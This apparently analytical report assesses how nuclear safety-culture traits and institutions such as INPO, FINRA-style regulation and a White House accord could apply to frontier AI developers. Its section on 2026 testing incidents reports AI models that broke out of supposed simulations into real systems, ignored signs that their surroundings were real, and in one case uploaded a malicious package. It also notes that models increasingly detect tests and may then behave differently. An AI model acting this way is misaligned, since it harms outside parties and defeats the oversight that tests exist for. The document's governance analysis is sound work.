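The Environment for Raising Concerns trait applies to AI developers almost unchanged, because employees in any industry can fear a manager's reaction. AI companies may complicate matters if they ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic has promised not to impose such terms where they could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The assessor can check that promise by reading the contracts.

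INPO's attribute on incentives (LA.3) also applies well to AI developers. A research manager whose promotion depends on a launch date faces much the same pressure as a plant manager whose bonus depends on output. Shares that gain value with each successful launch add to that pressure. INPO's 2004 advice to tie senior managers' incentives to long-term safety therefore fits AI developers too.

For problem resolution, software companies already have tools that track faults, but deciding what to record in them is harder. A leaking valve is plainly a fault, whereas a strange answer from a model may be a quirk or the first sign of something dangerous. One suggestion in the literature that Hatz reviews is for developers to decide in advance which events they must report. This would help stop the threshold from rising as staff grow used to odd behaviour, as the engineers at Davis-Besse grew used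 to boric acid. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) treats that habituation as a problem of organisation and culture as well as technology, and recommends naming it explicitly in staff training.

A company can install any of these parts and still lack a safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component-level "solution" and describes it instead as the condition under which junior staff can overrule their seniors on safety grounds. An assessor should therefore ask for examples of junior staff stopping something on those grounds, since a hotline that nobody has used is little evidence of a safety culture.

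Other attributes depend on engineering knowledge that AI developers lack. Under WP.2, a plant keeps its equipment within design margins and changes those margins "only through a systematic and rigorous process". Engineers can calculate the pressure that a reactor vessel will withstand, but nobody can yet calculate how capable a model may become before a given safeguard fails. Stelling and colleagues found that none of twelve companies had shown that its security or deployment safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

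The closest equivalent to a margin is the capability threshold in a company's safety framework, and INPO's rule about changes is still useful here. In February 2025 xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards, but the commitment was gone by August. The third version of Anthropic's policy removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a change that came with an explanation. The assessor can ask who proposed each change, what evidence they had and whether a launch was near.

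AI also lacks a well-defined safe state. When something unexpected happens, reactor operators can shut down the reactor and keep cooling the core, which continues to produce heat. An AI developer can halt a training run or withdraw a model from its customers, but it cannot recall a model once someone has copied or downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer therefore has to take the safe action before release, and sometimes before training.

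The duty to stop in QA.2 is similarly awkward, because conditions at the frontier are nearly always uncertain. According to Newtalk, Robinson pointed out that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently afterwards. Staff who took QA.2 literally would almost never start work. A workable version has the developer write down beforehand which surprises will stop the work, such as an unexplained jump in a test score or network traffic that should not exist.

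Stelling and colleagues found a similar divide. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis. They suggest that mature governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas risk analysis may require methods that do not exist yet.

The nuclear and AI recommendations conflict over whether safety reviewers should be able to overrule managers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends that safety staff report outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship, and that they be able to halt a deployment without being overridden by that chain. INPO holds that reviewers should advise the line managers who make the decisions. INPO's rule is easier to defend where a regulator can close the plant, because the managers then don't have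 the final say. Where no outside body has that power, the case for an independent veto is stronger, though a veto would make the single accountability in DM.3 less clear. OpenAI's framework has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risks and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders may decide without it, so an assessor would need to find out how often they have done so.

### Scoring documents and observing behaviour

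The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. The measure comes close to INPO's traits on leadership, respect and raising concerns, but it has no equivalent of the duty to stop in QA.2. Because the indicators are only examples, two signatories could offer quite different evidence. The surveys could also miss unhappy staff who do not reply.

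Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated AI developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power and aviation. Three of the criteria concern culture. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
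| Risk culture | Nvidia 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% | Eight of the twelve at 10% or below |
| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%, most others 10% or below |

The scores are based on what companies write, so they reveal little about conduct. xAI received 50 per cent for tone partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security", and 50 per cent for risk culture because it said it may survey its employees. Nvidia's 75 per cent is based on promises of safety drills and risk-aware habits in daily work. Anthropic's 90 per cent for speaking up has stronger support, since the company commits to an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge, but these are still commitments rather than evidence of practice. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present,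 not how good it is, and that practice may be better or worse than the document.

OpenAI illustrates the gap between a company's written framework and its practice. Its framework scored 90 per cent for having an advisory committee on risk and 35 per cent for governance overall, behind only Anthropic and G42. Robinson, who led the drafting of that framework, resigned over concerns about how carefully the company worked. Both judgements can be right, because a rating of the text could not have detected what Robinson described.

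In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors see non-public material in proportion to the confidence they are asked to provide. This material would include governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Among the governance records, an assessor could ask for board minutes. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would have more access, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

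The proposal also sets different schedules for different subjects. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. The nuclear industry similarly combines an assessment every two years with a regular review of records, but the proposal adds faster checks. Auditors could base their interview questions on the traits. For an assessment of culture, the second level is probably the lowest worth paying for, because an auditor who relies mainly on what the company chooses to provide will end up scoring documents again.

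### The 2026 testing incidents

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that AI agents escaped controlled spaces and attacked various targets over the summer, before Robinson's essay appeared. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but this finding does not cover a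 separate case that British government testers reported.

QA.2 applies to people, not to the models, even though the models carried on when the signs should have stopped them. An assessor would ask who was watching the tests, whether they could see the network traffic, and whether anyone noticed something odd and let the test run. The assessor could not answer these questions from Anthropic's findings about the models. If a contractor ran a test, the assessor would ask the contractor's staff the same questions.

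Under DM.2, the assessor asks whether somebody showed in the hours before the test that the environment was sealed, or whether everyone assumed it was because nobody had shown otherwise. A prompt that describes a simulation does not seal the environment. Given the misconfiguration, either nobody checked the connection or the check failed. These are different faults, and the assessor needs the pre-test checklist and the name of the person who signed it to tell them apart.

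The four attributes of problem resolution raise the most questions. Under PI.1 the assessor asks how each break-in was discovered, since a company that finds its own mistake is doing better than one that hears of it from the victim. PI.2 calls for evaluating the "extents of conditions", meaning how far the same fault reaches. Four incidents disclosed over six weeks could mean that Anthropic found one and then searched its old records thoroughly, or that the fault recurred after the first discovery. The assessor would need the dates of the tests, rather than the disclosures, to tell which happened. For PI.3 the assessor would try to reach the internet from a repaired test environment, and for PI.4 would search the company's logs for earlier, smaller leaks.

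Anthropic published the incidents and called its own models' behaviour misaligned, which counts in its favour under CO.3 (candour with outsiders) and CL.2 (self-critical assessment). But this is still a company's account of itself, so the British testers' case is valuable. An assessor can compare what the testers saw with Anthropic's records for the same period.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Under CL.1, on learning from others' experience, each developer should have checked its own test environments as soon as it heard of a rival's incident. To determine whether they did, the assessor needs the date of each break-in and the date each company first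 rechecked its network settings, because the order of the news reports does not show this.

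## What gave the traits force in nuclear power, and what AI developers have instead

A nuclear operator that hears of trouble at another company's plant has good reason to check its own. INPO's evaluators may ask whether the operator did, and its chief executive may have to defend the answer to other chief executives. This pressure comes from the institutions around the traits, which an AI developer would not acquire by adopting the traits word for word.

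### How INPO gets operators to act

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which monitors its members' operating data continuously and visits their sites periodically. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, considers the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has a stake in this judgement, because the NRC is cutting back its own oversight at the White House's direction and he has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, describes INPO's process in similar terms.

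INPO has no legal power to fine a plant or shut it down, so it relies on peer pressure among chief executives. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's 2010 article *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Those whose plants perform poorly must explain the problems and their planned solutions to the others. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power. Morris always knew what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The meetings may matter most because they hold the attention of the person who controls the budget.

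A poor record can also cost an operator money. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If a major accident exceeds that cover, every licensed operator owes an additional premium, so the operator of a well-run plant can end up paying for an accident at a badly run one.

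INPO keeps its evaluations private. Managers have less reason to hide a weakness if they expect the report to stay within the industry.

The NRC, whose rules bind every plant, stands behind INPO. Scott Morris says the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. People who have tried to copy INPO have recognised that the two bodies work together. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

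### "Hostages of each other"

Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why companies accepted such scrutiny. An accident at one plant turns the public and the government against all of them, so however well an operator runs its own reactors, it also needs the weakest operator in the country to improve. The industry had learned this from Three Mile Island, and saw it again in 2011, when the accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power.

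INPO's effect on plant performance is harder to show. US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time in the three years before the 2010 article. Utility officials gave INPO much of the credit, but regulation, equipment and the electricity market also changed over those three decades.

In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Khan (1998) built a computer simulation of how information flows between INPO and the industry, then linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility to represent what the utility learns. Camacho, who appears to be describing the same work, reports that INPO's efforts led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when their purpose was safety. This is plausible because a repair that prevents an accident often prevents a stoppage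 too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

But a simulation depends on its assumptions about how well utilities learn. Researchers could not easily check those assumptions against US operators outside INPO, because every US operator was a member. Shutdowns and output are also imperfect measures of the risk of a severe accident. The thesis came six years before INPO published its principles, so it is evidence for inspection and shared information but not for the list of traits. And INPO had existed for more than twenty years when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse.

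### The reactor startups that have not joined

Reactor companies founded since the Three Mile Island accident are now testing how well the arrangement works. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, nine companies were in a Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July. Only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment, and the other four did not answer.

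Scott Morris says that startups question any expense that does not directly help their profits, and that newcomers who have not seen INPO's benefits tend to regard it as more red tape. Aalo gave a different reason. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that INPO's model must be carefully adapted to small reactors, and that the company first wanted to understand how the NRC would oversee them. In the meantime, Aalo would use INPO's best practices.

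Place answered that the whole industry is at risk if it does not work together, and that plants' costs fall as they help one another improve. INPO has invited the newcomers onto an advisory committee where they can influence how it works with them. Its supplier programme had 11 vendors, and INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said these included most of the front-runners in the new market.

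Most startups have never built a reactor, and the supplier programme is separate from the membership that plant operators hold, so the low number in the pilot does not show that startups have rejected INPO. They may join once they need insurance or trained operators. But the pilot shows that knowing about a shared risk is not enough to make a new company join. Aalo's answer also counts against the hope that self-regulation can come before government rules, because Aalo wanted to see the government's rules before it committed.

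### Would one AI company's accident hurt the others?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) makes the fullest case for learning from these arrangements. It argues that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar initiatives could draw on AI companies' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. It draws four lessons from each industry and uses them to make five recommendations for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, and two for national regulators. The paper thus supports voluntary work alongside government, much as INPO works alongside the NRC.

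*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) applies Rees's phrase to AI. Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and that nuclear self-regulation offers them a blueprint. If one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take this as permission.

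In Rees's book, nuclear operators suffer from one another's accidents and so want one another to be careful, whereas each of Bhardwaj's firms, by moving fast, pushes the others to be less careful. A company in that position might welcome a common limit, but it has no particular reason to help a rival find its own faults. However, Bhardwaj also warns of reputational and legal consequences for the industry, and the analogy depends on this claim.

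There is some evidence that government alarm about one AI developer can spread to others. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

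However, AI developers compete for the same customers. Most US utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so one operator's shutdown won few customers for another. If an AI model goes offline, its users can move to a rival's model the same day. Thomas's design relies partly on this rivalry, because it expects members to want their competitors scrutinised. The rivalry may help enforcement, but it discourages the candour INPO depends on. A company is unlikely to describe its near misses to a competitor that could mention them to a customer.

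The premise therefore probably holds for a disaster large enough to lead to strict laws for every developer. It is much weaker for smaller incidents, such as the break-ins during testing in 2026, because a rival with a clean record might gain from them. This is a serious problem because small incidents are the ones companies most need to tell each other about to prevent a large one. Legislators could strengthen the common interest by making developers share the cost of a major accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors, but no comparable US law applies to AI.

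### Objections to relying on safety culture

David Manheim, who has written on building a safety culture for AI, points out that most safety cultures rest on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. People also pay more attention when failures can hurt them personally. Many AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and they fall mainly on people outside the company. There is also less agreement about what the risks are. The testing incidents weaken this objection somewhat, because checking that a test environment has no route to the internet is as routine as checking a valve. Manheim also sees promise in audits and in deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, which could supply new routines. But a company could become very good at sealing test environments without getting any practice with the dangers that worry Manheim most.

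The sociologist Susan Silbey made a broader criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), arguing that managers cannot install a culture as they would a device, and that talk about culture can draw attention away from who holds power and controls resources. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes up this argument and warns of companies that treat the rituals of risk management as an end in themselves. Its example is Boeing, which suppressed safety work on a new subsystem in the 737 MAX 8 because of business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version had key differences that pilots did not know about. More reminders to keep a questioning attitude would have done little about that pressure. INPO's best defence against this criticism is that it takes its findings to chief executives and that its leadership traits cover funding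 and rewards. An assessor who reads only survey results and does not examine the budget cannot make the same defence.

In *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014), Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized the NRC for endorsing nine traits but requiring none, so that a plant with no traits was as acceptable to it as a plant with all nine. This is right about the policy statement but understates the NRC's powers. Its regulations require plants to correct significant faults and forbid them from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns, and a regulator can enforce rules like these without measuring anyone's values.

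Lochbaum also obtained a report on the NRC's own culture. Staff in its Texas regional office told a focus group that they had complained about a supervisor to a more senior manager under an "open door" policy, and that the supervisor had promptly confronted them. One participant said they would never file a formal dissent because an unsuccessful one would be "a black mark". Findings from a focus group in one office can't be generalized to the whole agency, but they are a good reason to ask AI auditors and regulators how they treat their own dissenters.

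INPO can be candid because its evaluations are private, but this means that people who live near a plant cannot read them or judge whether the operator acted on them. In nuclear power this is tolerable because the NRC publishes its own inspection findings. If the AI industry copied the private reviews without a public inspector, the public would have only the industry's word to rely on. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest a workable compromise for tests of models: public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for the government. Assessors could treat culture similarly by publishing the main weaknesses and the company's response, while keeping interview notes private.

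### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms must join and fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in favour of one in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) then reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

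Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing models in the United States. These tests could catch a dangerous model, but they would not show whether the company had ignored an engineer's warning about it.

Thomas's design comes closer to assessing culture. Examiners would audit a developer's practices, from selecting data to monitoring after release. Each company would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the regulator's board. Officers who sign off safety evaluations might need a licence from the regulator. Because they could take the licence to another employer, they might find it easier to refuse to sign.

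To judge culture as INPO does, the examiners would also need to interview staff in private, observe launch decisions and read the advice that managers overruled. INPO can discuss a plant's attitudes frankly partly because a separate body, the NRC, imposes the penalties. If one AI regulator both reviewed culture and imposed penalties, managers would again have reason to coach their staff. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving the culture reviews to a separate team and penalising companies only for retaliation, false statements or failure to act on a finding.

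Industry funding is another concern. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose paying for the safety standards with neutral money and tying companies' contributions to guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones. FINRA's safeguard is its board, where public governors outnumber industry governors 12 to 10, according to Thomas. This safeguard may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the financial record that self-regulatory bodies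 can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight, and INPO's history suggests the same.

### The White House accord

The arrangement AI companies have signed is looser. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI.) The accord's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with scope for federal legislation later.

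The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary, and the companies had set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

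They have not settled who may do that work either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep its largest risks outside the scope of the audit. The gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them.

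The table compares the two AI arrangements with the nuclear one. The FINRA column follows Thomas's design, and the last row is a judgement about what each arrangement lacks.

| | INPO and the NRC | FINRA-style regulator | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | INPO voluntary, NRC rules binding | Mandatory for frontier developers | Voluntary |
| Examiners | INPO's evaluators and NRC inspectors | The regulator's own staff | An auditor whom the company hires |
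| Who reviews serious problems | Other chief executives, and the NRC | The regulator's board, then a government agency and the courts | The company's independent board committee |
| If a company does not act | Pressure from peers and insurers, then NRC enforcement | Extra tests, fines or suspension of a model | No binding penalty |
| To add for assessing culture | Published findings | Private staff interviews, kept apart from penalties | Culture in the audit's scope, access to staff, a deadline and comparison between companies |

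The accord's additions would not need a new law. The companies could instruct their auditors to cover culture as well as technical controls, and give them at least the access that Brundage and colleagues propose for their second assurance level. The auditors could report to the independent board committee, which could also hear directly from staff whose concerns managers had dismissed. Managers would still make the decisions, as INPO's rule on line authority requires, but would have to explain them.

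Comparison between companies would be harder to arrange. The White House task force that agreed the dates already brings the six companies together, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told them to disclose incidents. It could also require the chief executives to meet every year and answer one another's questions about their audits. Thomas thinks that safety coordination between competitors requires an exception to antitrust law, so these meetings would need one. The auditors would also have to ask the same questions at all six companies, or the chief executives would have little to compare.
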